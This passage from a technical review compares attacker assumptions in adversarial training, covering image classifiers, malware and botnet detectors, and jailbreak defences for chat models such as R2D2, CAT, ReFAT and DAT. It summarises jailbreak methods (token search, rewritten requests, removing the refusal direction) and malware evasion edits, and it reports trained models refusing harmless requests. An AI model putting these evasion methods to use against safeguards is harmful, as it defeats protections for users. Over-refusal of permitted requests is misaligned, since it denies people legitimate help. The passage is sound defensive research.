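| Training method | Forward-backward pairs per update | Time | Changes kept between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 3 hours | None |
| Ten-step search | 11 | 33 hours | None |
| Single-step search | 2 | 6 hours | None |
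| One step from a stored starting point | 2 | 6 hours | 614 MB |
| Free training | 1 | 3 hours | 1.6 MB |
| One change per class | 1 | 3 hours | 0.12 MB |
| One change for all images | 1 | 3 hours | 0.01 MB |

A shared attacker is never stronger than a per-sample attacker with the same cap, because the per-sample attacker can choose to make the same change to every sample. A network that withstands every per-sample change within the cap therefore also withstands every shared change, but the reverse may not be true.

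For a linear classifier, sharing may lose nothing. If each malicious sample can move by up to $c$ in any direction, the same change lowers every sample's score the most, because that change depends only on the weights. One shared change to the malicious class then gives exactly the same loss as 2,500 separate ones. If legitimate samples can also move, the change for them must be in the opposite direction, so one change per class is still enough. A single change for both classes would be weaker, because lowering the scores of malicious samples would also lower those of legitimate ones.

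This equality fails when the limits differ between samples, as they do for word deletion. It also fails for neural networks, where the most harmful direction varies from one input to the next. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to input $i$. For a small cap $r$ on the Euclidean length of the change, the increases in the average loss are approximately

$$\text{per sample: } \frac{r}{n}\sum_i\|g_i\|,\qquad \text{shared: } r\,\Bigl\|\frac1n\sum_i g_i\Bigr\|.$$

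If two inputs have gradients of length 1 in the same direction, both attackers raise the loss by $r$. If the gradients are at right angles, the shared attacker raises it by only $0.71r$, and if they point in opposite directions, it doesn't raise the loss at all. The defender can compute one gradient per input on a trained network to estimate how much weaker the shared attack is before relying on it for training.

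Some attackers apply the same change to every input. For example, a spammer might paste the same paragraph of innocent words into every message, or someone might put a sticker on a camera lens. Assuming a shared change is more accurate for these attackers, and training against separate changes would waste time on attacks they can't carry out.

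## Does the finer assumption give better protection?

Finer assumptions about the attacker have greatly improved protection in some applications and made no difference in others. Two groups of researchers found that training a Windows malware detector on realistic attacks stopped nearly all evasion by attacks of the same kind, while training on unrealistic attacks stopped almost none of it. Unrealistic attacks were enough for training detectors of botnet traffic. A third group got its best malware detector by training on files that no longer ran. In image recognition, networks trained with a separate budget for every image are weaker against an attacker who can divide the same total budget unevenly among the images.

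### Per-sample training against a shared budget

Adversarial training of image classifiers often assumes that the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, tested such networks against an attacker who had to meet this limit only on average across images. They attacked leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, on the CIFAR-10 test images. The root mean square of the changes across images could be at most 8 levels, so the attacker could change one image by 16 levels if three others were left alone.

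| Limit on the attacker | Accuracy with a per-sample budget | Accuracy with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel (8/255) | 57.7% | 45.5% |
| Euclidean length of the change (0.5) | 75.8% | 61.7% |

The shared budget allows everything that the per-sample budget allows, so some drop was certain. In the experiment, the drop was 12 to 14 points on average. The attacker gains by ignoring images that the network already gets wrong, making small changes to those near the decision boundary, and saving the rest of the budget for harder ones.

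Most of this effect disappears with a standard attack objective. When Bai and colleagues ran the shared-budget attack with two common loss functions, accuracy under the pixel limit stayed at 61% and 79%, which would have made the shared-budget attacker look weaker than the per-sample one. Accuracy fell to 45.5% only when they used a loss that gives the attacker no further reward once an image is misclassified.

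How much the drop matters depends on whether large changes to a few images would reveal the attack. If a person looks at every image, the attacker has to limit the change to each one, so the per-sample figure is relevant. An attacker who sends thousands of images to an automatic filter may not have to limit each change.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, made a related comparison on an undefended network. Their method, FlowDRO, trains a second network to shift the whole distribution of images towards one with a high loss, then applies the same map to new images. With the average squared change held equal, FlowDRO lowered accuracy from 87% to 24%, while two per-sample attacks lowered it to 61% and 42%. This gap probably overstates the advantage of working at the distribution level. The weaker per-sample attack limited the Euclidean length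 of each change, which is the quantity the comparison held equal, while the other limited the change to each pixel. A thorough search should therefore have made the weaker attack at least as strong as the other.

### Training against the shared budget

In 2025, Bai and colleagues trained networks against the attacker that had done so much damage in their earlier tests. They started from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when the attacker can change the network's prediction, and replaced the per-sample budget in the penalty with a shared one:

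$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,f_\theta(x))\bigr]+\beta\max_{\mathbb{E}\|x'-x\|^2\le r^2}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\bigr].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and $\beta$, set to 6, controls the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and stability.

A shared budget is awkward to train with because the amount available for one batch depends on all the other images, and it changes whenever the weights do. Bai and colleagues estimate it. Before each batch, they measure the sensitivity $g$ of the loss on a random tenth of the training images and give the batch a budget of

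$$r_B=r\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{batch}}[g^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}[g^2]}}.$$

A batch twice as sensitive as the sample gets twice the budget, which a 20-step attack then divides among the batch's images.

With 40,000 training images and batches of 512, the attack requires about 10,000 image gradients per batch, and the estimate adds another 4,000, one for each image in a tenth of the training set. A search with a shared budget therefore takes roughly 40% longer than a per-sample search with the same number of steps. Some leading networks use 20 million synthetic images, and a tenth of that data would be two million images for every batch. Bai and colleagues consider this infeasible and suggest a smaller sample.

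They fine-tuned five networks that already resisted per-sample attacks, for up to 20 passes through the data. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Original training | Unaltered images | Per-sample attack | Shared-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 100 passes | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only, 115 passes | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
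| With extra photographs, 400 passes | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| With synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| With synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

All five networks became more robust to the shared-budget attack and less accurate on unaltered images. The two trained only on CIFAR-10 also improved against per-sample attacks, while the other three, which had been trained on extra images as well, got worse. Bai and colleagues attribute the losses to the fine-tuning data, which contained none of the extra images.

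These are the best results from several settings for each network, and the choice matters. Fine-tuning all the layers of the fourth network at a higher learning rate lowered its accuracy under the shared-budget attack from 53% to 19%. The experiment also did not include networks fine-tuned equally long against per-sample attacks, so the gains in the first two rows may partly come from additional training. Still, a gain of 7 to 10 points against the shared-budget attacker suggests that per-sample training left a weakness that training under the coarser assumption could reduce.

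### Do training attacks have to be realistic?

The main argument for sample-level assumptions is that they can include rules about what an attacker can do in a particular application. Image experiments don't test this argument, but Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested it in three applications in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained some classifiers on realistic attacks, which produce examples that could exist in the real world, and others on unrealistic attacks, which ignore some or all of the rules. They then tested all the classifiers against realistic attacks. Within each application, both kinds of training used the same number of altered examples.

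The table shows the percentage of attacked samples that each classifier got right, and how much longer it took to generate a realistic example than an unrealistic one.

| | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks | Time per realistic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 | 4.7 times |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 | 4.7 times |
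| News articles | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 | 4.7 times |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 7.9 times |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9 | 100 | 100 | 7.9 times |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8 | 100 | 100 | 7.9 times |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 | 22,650 times |

(The malware row uses plain gradient attacks as the unrealistic ones.)

For text, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy", and the unrealistic one changed single letters. Training on changed letters gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Extending the training on changed letters from five passes to 20 didn't close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the changed letters unrealistic partly because a spelling checker removed 87% of the successful attacks. But spammers commonly change letters, so the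 same attack would count as realistic in spam filtering.

Botnet traffic is the clearest case in which realism was unnecessary. Network traffic must satisfy strict rules. For example, more packets mean more bytes. None of the examples from the gradient attack satisfied all the rules, but training on those examples completely protected the detector against a realistic attack that satisfied them all. Both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one network port. Training on the realistic attack also reduced performance more on unaltered traffic. On the Virut data, the detector's ROC AUC (the probability that it ranks a random malicious sample above a random legitimate one) fell from 80% to 72% with realistic training, but only to 79% with unrealistic training.

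For Windows malware, the realistic attack edited program files, ran them in isolation and kept those that still worked. It took about 19 hours to generate 1,500 examples, while the gradient attack took three seconds. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried a compromise, an attack that obeys known rules about the features. For example, the number of functions a program imports can't be smaller than the number of individual imports listed. This attack took 15 hours to generate 1,500 examples, all of which satisfied the rules, but training on them left the detector no more robust than before. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples, with or without the rules, didn't help either.

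These findings are about particular attacks and models, and the explanation Dyrmishi and colleagues offer for them is more tentative. They measured whether the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved samples in similar directions and over similar distances. The cosine similarity of the directions (1 when identical, 0 when at right angles) averaged about 0.9 for text and botnet traffic but only 0.39 for malware. The realistic malware attack also moved samples thousands of times as far as the unrealistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help if they resemble realistic ones in both direction and distance.

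This fits the failure on malware, but it doesn't explain why the protection was complete for botnet traffic and only partial for text, when the similarities were about the same in both. The malware comparison also changed two things at once, because the unrealistic attacks both broke the rules and made very small changes. Their failure may have had as much to do with distance as with the broken rules.

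### Programs that run and files that don't

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger benefit from realistic training in a model that forms part of a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did when it ran in isolation, such as the files it opened and the commands it executed. The paper's method, AutoRobust, trains an attacker by trial and error to edit these reports. The attacker can add entries and replace many existing ones, such as file names, but it can't remove entries or replace the names of system functions, because either change could break the program.

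An attacker with up to 1,000 edits per report evaded the undefended model in 73.8% of cases. Training on gradient attacks lowered this only to 72.2%, while 15 rounds of AutoRobust lowered it to zero. With 2,000 edits, the attacker evaded the AutoRobust-trained model in 1.6% of cases. Accuracy on unaltered programs stayed at 99%.

Training took about 45 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that it would have taken seven years if they had rebuilt and run a program after every edit. Instead, they worked out in advance which changes to a report correspond to possible changes to a program. This let the defender keep the detailed constraints without running a slow test on every example, although someone had to study the application first.

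The final test used a new attacker trained from scratch, in case the model had only learned to resist one particular attacker. But the new attacker was limited to the same list of permitted edits, which excludes rewriting source code to remove suspicious behaviour. Malware authors usually have their own source code and could make such changes, so the result of zero depends on an assumption that some real attackers can break.

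Some detectors read a program's raw bytes rather than a report, so an attacker has to alter the program itself. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained such detectors on altered programs designed to keep working. They used three attacks. The first replaces instructions with equivalent ones, the second moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends bytes that never run. With the original version of the first attack, one pass through the training data would have taken 31 years of computing. Faster code, shorter searches and 140 parallel workers cut a pass to between one and ten days.

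In the best cases, training lowered the success rate of attacks that replaced instructions from 26% to 6%, of those that moved code from 90% to 5%, and of those that appended bytes from 84% to 30%. When Lucas and colleagues trained on programs whose code was moved at random, the programs stayed intact, but the attack still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% when they chose the moves that most misled the detector. Even a short search for those moves helped. One round of changes per program took 28 seconds and lowered the success rate to 30%, while ten rounds took 101 seconds and lowered it to 9%.

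A year later, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, reported better protection from training on altered files that didn't have to work as programs. Its method, GreedyBlock, finds up to five blocks of bytes that strongly influence the detector and overwrites them with misleading values, even if the file no longer runs. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the most robust detector from each kind of training. The last two attacks could add 5% to the file size.

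| Trained on | Replaced instructions | Moved code | Appended bytes | Malware detected without an attack | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered programs | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Replaced instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appended bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
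| Misleading bytes, scattered | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 2 days |
| Misleading bytes, in blocks | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

(Detection rates are at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The times add up the work of all processors.)

Training with GreedyBlock protected better than training with all three realistic attacks together, and took about a sixteenth of the time. Part of the difference comes from selection, because Lucas and colleagues trained 375 GreedyBlock detectors with different settings, picked the best one using 100 malicious files, and reported its result on those same files. Attacking all 375 took several months. Some of the detectors also ignored a random part of each file during training, which discourages reliance on a few bytes, so the gain may not come from the altered files alone.

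*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) says realistic training of raw-byte detectors takes 8 to 12 times as long as ordinary training. Lucas and colleagues report times that suggest a much higher figure. Their fastest GreedyBlock runs took just over a day, less than a hundredth of the time needed to train on all three attacks.

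Tsingenopoulos and colleagues recommend training on every change that an attacker could make and on no others. GreedyBlock's success is hard to reconcile with excluding the others, because the files it produces are broken. These files may still help in training because they look to the detector much like real attacks, which also place misleading bytes next to each other. Scattering the bytes removes this resemblance, and the scattered version did far worse. If this explanation is right, a training example has to resemble a real attack in the features that the classifier uses, but it doesn't have to be a working program. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't confirm the explanation.

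### When the attacker breaks the assumption

The main objection to fine assumptions is that a defender who describes one way of altering malware in great detail may lead the attacker to choose another. The table also contains the best evidence for this objection. The detector trained on replaced instructions stopped 93% of those attacks, but an attacker who appended bytes instead got through 94% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. This detector took the longest to train, and its training covered the attack that had been least successful to begin with.

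Training against the wrong size of attack did less harm than training against the wrong kind. In the 2023 experiments, detectors trained on moved code that added 1% to the file size resisted attacks that added 5% about as well as detectors trained on all the sizes. Protection also carried over between similar attacks. Text classifiers that Dyrmishi and colleagues trained on one method of choosing synonyms also resisted a second method much better than ordinary classifiers did.

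One argument for fine assumptions is that loose ones reduce accuracy on legitimate data or unaltered malware. The free-range SVM of Zhou and colleagues, for example, ended up giving every web page the same label. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues trained one malware detector on files with appended data amounting to 1% of the file size, and another on a mixture of 1%, 3% and 5%. The first resisted attacks with appended bytes better than an undefended detector did, but the second resisted them worse and detected only 17% of unaltered malware, compared with 96% for the undefended detector at the same false-alarm rate.

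Distribution-level assumptions can also be too pessimistic. In biometric verification, a common worst-case assumption is that a fake fingerprint or face produces the same distribution of match scores as the real one. Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption with actual fakes on systems that combine both traits, in *Security Evaluation of Biometric Authentication Systems under Real Spoofing Attacks*. They confirmed that faking one trait can defeat such a system, but also found that the assumption can overestimate the risk and lead to an overly conservative design.

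In the earlier example of a door with a fingerprint reader and a camera, the fingerprint favored a genuine user by 48 to 1 when fakes were assumed to produce any score with equal probability. If fakes are assumed to score exactly like real fingers, it favors the user by only about 10 to 1. Suppose bad light gives a genuine user a face score that favors an impostor by 20 to 1. The door still opens for that user under the first assumption, but not under the second.

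But the botnet and GreedyBlock results show that a looser assumption doesn't always reduce accuracy. On botnet traffic, the detectors trained on unrealistic attacks performed better on unaltered data than those trained on realistic ones, and GreedyBlock detected as much unaltered malware as the undefended detector. The reply therefore applies only to some loose assumptions, and a defender can check whether it applies to theirs by testing the trained classifier on unaltered data. It is harder to test whether an assumption is too narrow, because the defender would need examples of attacks that nobody has anticipated.

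The one-dimensional example allows a rough comparison of the two assumptions. A defender who believes that malicious samples scoring below 1 can't change puts the boundary at −1, which makes no errors if the belief is true but lets 10% of malicious samples evade if it is false. A boundary at −2 removes this risk but flags 10% of legitimate samples. Suppose that both classes are equally common, a missed attack is $k$ times as serious as a false alarm, and the belief is wrong with probability $q$. The expected losses are then proportional to $kq$ for the first boundary and 1 for the second, so the defender should rely on the finer assumption only if $q<1/k$. With $k=5$, for example, the finer assumption is worth using if its chance of being wrong is below one in five.

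## How does the choice affect adversarial training of language models?

The sample-level attack was at first so slow that it was the main obstacle to adversarial training of language models. Researchers have since made it hundreds of times faster, and one group found that training against a coarser attack protects models about as well. But the resulting models still fail when someone words a harmful request in a way the training prompts didn't cover. Some newer methods therefore work at both levels, modeling the distribution of harmful prompts and searching for the worst change to each one.

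A chat model that refuses harmful requests acts much like a classifier. The harmful requests are its malicious samples, and evasion, usually called a jailbreak, means altering a request until the model complies. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm. The attacker has far more freedom than a malware author, because they can use almost any wording that still conveys the request.

### Searching through words

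A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an attacker can add 20 tokens to a request and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible additions. Gradients can suggest promising replacements, but one token can't be changed gradually into another, so the search has to run the model on hundreds of candidates, keep the best one and repeat. According to *HarmBench* (2024), a set of tests for attacks and defences, one such search takes 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters.

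*HarmBench* also introduced R2D2, a training method that avoids starting each search from scratch by keeping a pool of 180 attacked prompts. For each weight update, it draws eight prompts, improves each with five search steps and returns them to the pool, so later draws continue where earlier ones stopped. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Adversarial training of image classifiers can also store attacks between passes, but 180 short texts take up almost no memory.

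Running full searches for 500 updates would have taken about 56 days on one processor. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight processors, equivalent to about 5 days on one. Attacks found by search then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2-trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had no added defense but was already known for resisting such attacks. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, such as having another language model rewrite the request.

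*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered some harmful requests phrased as polite questions. Harmful requests in the usual training sets are mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. Longer searches around the same commands would probably not have corrected this.

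### Perturbing numbers instead of words

A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in all later calculations. Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes these numbers directly. Each token's embedding can move by at most $r$, and ten gradient steps replace the search through words. If $y^{\text{harm}}$ is a harmful answer to the prompt $x$ and $y^{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal, the loss on the perturbed prompt is

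$$\log p_\theta(y^{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely. A second loss, on ordinary conversations, stops the model from refusing everything. (The attacker here maximises only the first term of the learner's loss, so treating the finished attack as fixed is an approximation even if the search is perfect.)

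The perturbed embeddings usually correspond to no actual words, so CAT trains on prompts that nobody could type. This training still protected against real attacks, as training on broken files did for the malware detectors. On the Zephyr model, rewritten requests succeeded 40% of the time after training with R2D2 and 10% after training with CAT. A variant of CAT without the perturbations brought no gain. Models that better resisted perturbed embeddings also better resisted words found by search, with a correlation of 0.99, although the reported significance level is consistent with a sample of only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses this transfer from embeddings to words in a simplified, linear model.

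One CAT attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, while five R2D2 search steps take 2,565 forward and 5 backward. Xhonneux and colleagues estimated a 299-fold reduction over a whole training run. However, they assumed that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with batches of 256, while *HarmBench* reports 500 updates with eight attacked prompts each. The attacks in that smaller run took about 10 million passes, compared with at most 1 million for CAT's 780 updates with batches of 64. CAT therefore needs at least ten times fewer passes, and the reduction in time is larger. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT finishes in about 42 minutes on one A100.

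Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's later internal states instead of the embeddings. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that searching for the perturbation with eight gradient steps still takes about two thirds of the computation. They run the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from certain layers, and train only a tiny set of added parameters. Together, these changes cut the computation per update by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. They tested language models used as classifiers, not chat models.

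### One direction for all harmful requests

A much larger saving comes from giving up the separate search for each prompt. Earlier work had found that chat models represent the decision to refuse largely along one direction in their internal states. To find it, one averages the states for many harmful requests, averages those for many harmless ones, and subtracts. Let $u$ be this difference scaled to length 1. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaces the state $h$ of a harmful request with

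$$h'=h-u\,u^\top h,$$

and trains the model to refuse anyway. It does this at every layer, for a random share of the harmful requests.

This is close to a distribution-level attacker. The direction depends on the averages of the two classes, and the same transformation applies to every harmful request. In the notation of Farokhi's game, the transformation is $x'=Ax$ with $A=I-uu^\top$ and no noise. Requests still move by different distances, each equal to the size of the request's component along $u$. No budget limits these distances, but requests can move only along $u$.

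ReFAT recomputes $u$ every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The table shows its results on Llama 3 8B. The last column counts the passes per training example, including the weight update.

| Training | Searched words succeed | Rewritten requests succeed | Removing the refusal direction succeeds | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
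| Refusals, no attack | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT is slightly worse than CAT and LAT against words found by search and better against rewritten requests, but on Mistral 7B it beat CAT against both attacks. It uses about a ninth as many passes as CAT and LAT. Yu and colleagues say ReFAT takes 1,700 times less computation than R2D2, but that ratio counts only forward passes. With backward passes included, the ratio is about 1,000.

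One shared direction can do this well only if most attacks on different requests have a similar effect inside the model. Yu and colleagues tested this by restoring the component along $u$ in prompts that had successfully attacked the model, which made most of the attacks fail. They also compared $u$ with 99 random directions of the same length, and $u$ was among the most damaging. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions seldom affects any particular behaviour.

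The choice of prompts has little effect on the refusal direction. *AnchorRep* (2026) recomputed a similar direction with different samples, numbers of prompts and phrasings of the refusals, and its cosine similarity to the original never fell below 0.94. It did not test other languages, though, and some successful attacks on ReFAT's Llama model led it to answer in Italian or in slang, far from the instructions used to compute $u$. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), whose method also removes the refusal direction at random during training, reports better robustness in five languages without language-specific data. The method also remained robust when the attacker computed the direction in other ways.

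A set of shared directions is a middle option between one shared direction and a separate search for each prompt. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) found that models trained against a single change to their internal states in each round were considerably more vulnerable than models trained against a varied set. A selection of 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as the full set, so variety seems to have mattered more than number.

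### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, blame the remaining failures on the training prompts. A model may withstand a long search and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it. Their explanation separates two errors. Let $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ be the loss after the worst perturbation of a prompt, $\hat\ell$ the loss after the perturbation that the search actually finds, and $q$ the true distribution of harmful prompts and answers. With $n$ training pairs $z_i$, the true risk exceeds the measured training loss by

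$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell_{\text{rob}}]-\frac1n\sum_i\ell_{\text{rob}}(z_i)}_{\text{error in covering the prompts}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\bigl(\ell_{\text{rob}}(z_i)-\hat\ell(z_i)\bigr)}_{\text{error in finding the worst perturbation}}.$$

More gradient steps reduce only the second error. Hu and colleagues' Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) generates new prompts to reduce the first. It gives a diffusion language model the opening of a harmful answer and has it fill in the prompt. A diffusion model can do this because it can fill gaps anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model predicts each token from those before it and so can't easily write a prompt to fit an answer.

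For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues sample 1,000 prompts this way. They run each prompt on the model they want to protect, score the answers for harmfulness and keep the 16 most effective prompts. Training then perturbs the embeddings of these 1,600 prompts as in CAT. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\Bigr]+\lambda\,L_{\text{KL}},$$

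where $D_{\text{harm}}$ is the set of harmful answers and $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model. The last term penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on ordinary conversations.

DAT therefore combines a distribution-level assumption about where harmful prompts lie with a sample-level assumption about how the attacker can change each one. The attacker chooses $\delta$ but cannot influence the distribution, which stays fixed during training. With a Wasserstein ball, by contrast, the attacker picks the worst distribution in the ball. The per-sample budget is also unusual, because Hu and colleagues set the cap on distance so high that only the number of gradient steps limits the attack.

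A short proof connects the two distributions. Suppose the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. For a given answer $y$, the expected losses under the true and the modelled prompts differ by at most

$$\Bigl|\sum_x\bigl(q(x\mid y)-p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)\bigr)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y)\Bigr|\ \le\ M\sum_x\bigl|q(x\mid y)-p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)\bigr|.$$

The last sum is twice the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance averages at most $\varepsilon$ over the harmful answers, the two risks differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, they differ by at most 1.

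The bound is more useful as an explanation of the idea than as a guarantee. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing $q$. For long texts, $\varepsilon$ could be close to 1, which would put the bound close to $2M$, a limit that holds for any two distributions. The 16 prompts selected as most effective out of 1,000 also no longer follow $p_{\text{diff}}$. Finally, $q$ describes natural language, but an attacker who has learned which prompts fail will look for unusual ones. The bound covers this shift only to the extent that $\delta$ can reproduce it.

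### What the two levels contribute

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 behaviours from another collection. "Random changes" are many copies of a request with scrambled letters and capitals, and "sampled prompts" come from a diffusion model. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both searched words and perturbed embeddings. The last column shows how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model still answers.

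| Model and training | Searched words | Random changes | Sampled prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Sampling only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, none | 92% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
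| CAT | 9% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 5% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

On Llama, training that perturbed embeddings without new prompts (CAT) left 88% of behaviours open to at least one attack, as did training that sampled prompts without perturbing them. Combining the two reduced this to 36%. CAT failed on sampled prompts and the sampling-only model failed on random changes, so neither level could replace the other.

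However, DAT's advantage over the earlier methods comes almost entirely from the sampled prompts, which were produced by the same method as its training data. On Llama, DAT did slightly worse than CAT against searched words. The tests don't include past-tense requests or translations, the two failures that motivated the work. On Qwen, DAT also used 40 gradient steps per attack, while CAT used 20.

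The quality of the sampled prompts mattered more than their number. In a separate experiment, training on 16 prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered the success rate of sampled prompts from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective left the success rate at 61%, which is worse than the 54% from training on a single good prompt.

DAT made both models clearly less useful. After DAT, Qwen answered 46.4% of the harmless requests, down from 74.8%, and its score on school science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%. Llama lost about 20 points on the harmless requests but almost nothing on general knowledge. CAT caused the same loss on Llama and a smaller one on Qwen. A larger $\lambda$ or fewer attack steps preserves more usefulness. Hu and colleagues report that on Llama, DAT still resisted sampled prompts better than CAT and MixAT at comparable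 levels of compliance.

The DAT paper doesn't report how many processor-hours the method needs. The attacks on Llama take about 192,000 forward-backward pairs (1,600 prompts × 6 passes through the data × 20 steps), and the same number of perturbed prompts would take as long in CAT. DAT also has to generate 100,000 prompts, answer each one and score the answers. Since writing an answer requires a pass through the model for every token, this preparation may well take longer than the training. But a defender only has to do it once, and the prompts transfer well between models.

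### Broader training without a diffusion model

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add a distribution-level attacker that requires no new prompts. Their method, WARDEN, perturbs each prompt's embeddings as usual and then lets the attacker change how much each prompt counts. The attacker can choose any weighting within a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of equal weights. By duality, the prompts' weights in training are proportional to

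$$\exp\bigl(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)\bigr),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on prompt $i$ after its perturbation, $\kappa$ is a small constant and $\lambda$ is the price of uneven weights. Two prompts with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 12% and 88% if $\lambda+\kappa=1$, but 45% and 55% if it is 10.

WARDEN's reweighting adds almost no computation. On Mistral 7B, it cut the average success rate of four attacks from 10% to about 6% for CAT, and from 44% to 21% for a variant of CAT. On Zephyr, it cut the variant's average from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. Each test used only 40 harmful behaviours. Unlike a Wasserstein ball, a KL ball around the training set contains only distributions over prompts already in the set, so WARDEN can't correct for a missing language or phrasing.

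A defender can also train a second language model to produce the attacks. In *CHASE* (2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues reward an attacker model for rewriting requests so that they get past the defended model and keep their original intent. The attacker learns to turn any request into a distribution of rewrites, much like the $p(x'\mid x)$ in Russu's formula, so it needs no new search for each request. Training the defender on these rewrites lowered a score for harmful answers by an average of 43.2% across five kinds of attack it had not seen. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise as well. The defended model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on a test of conversation quality fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

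### When an answer has already begun

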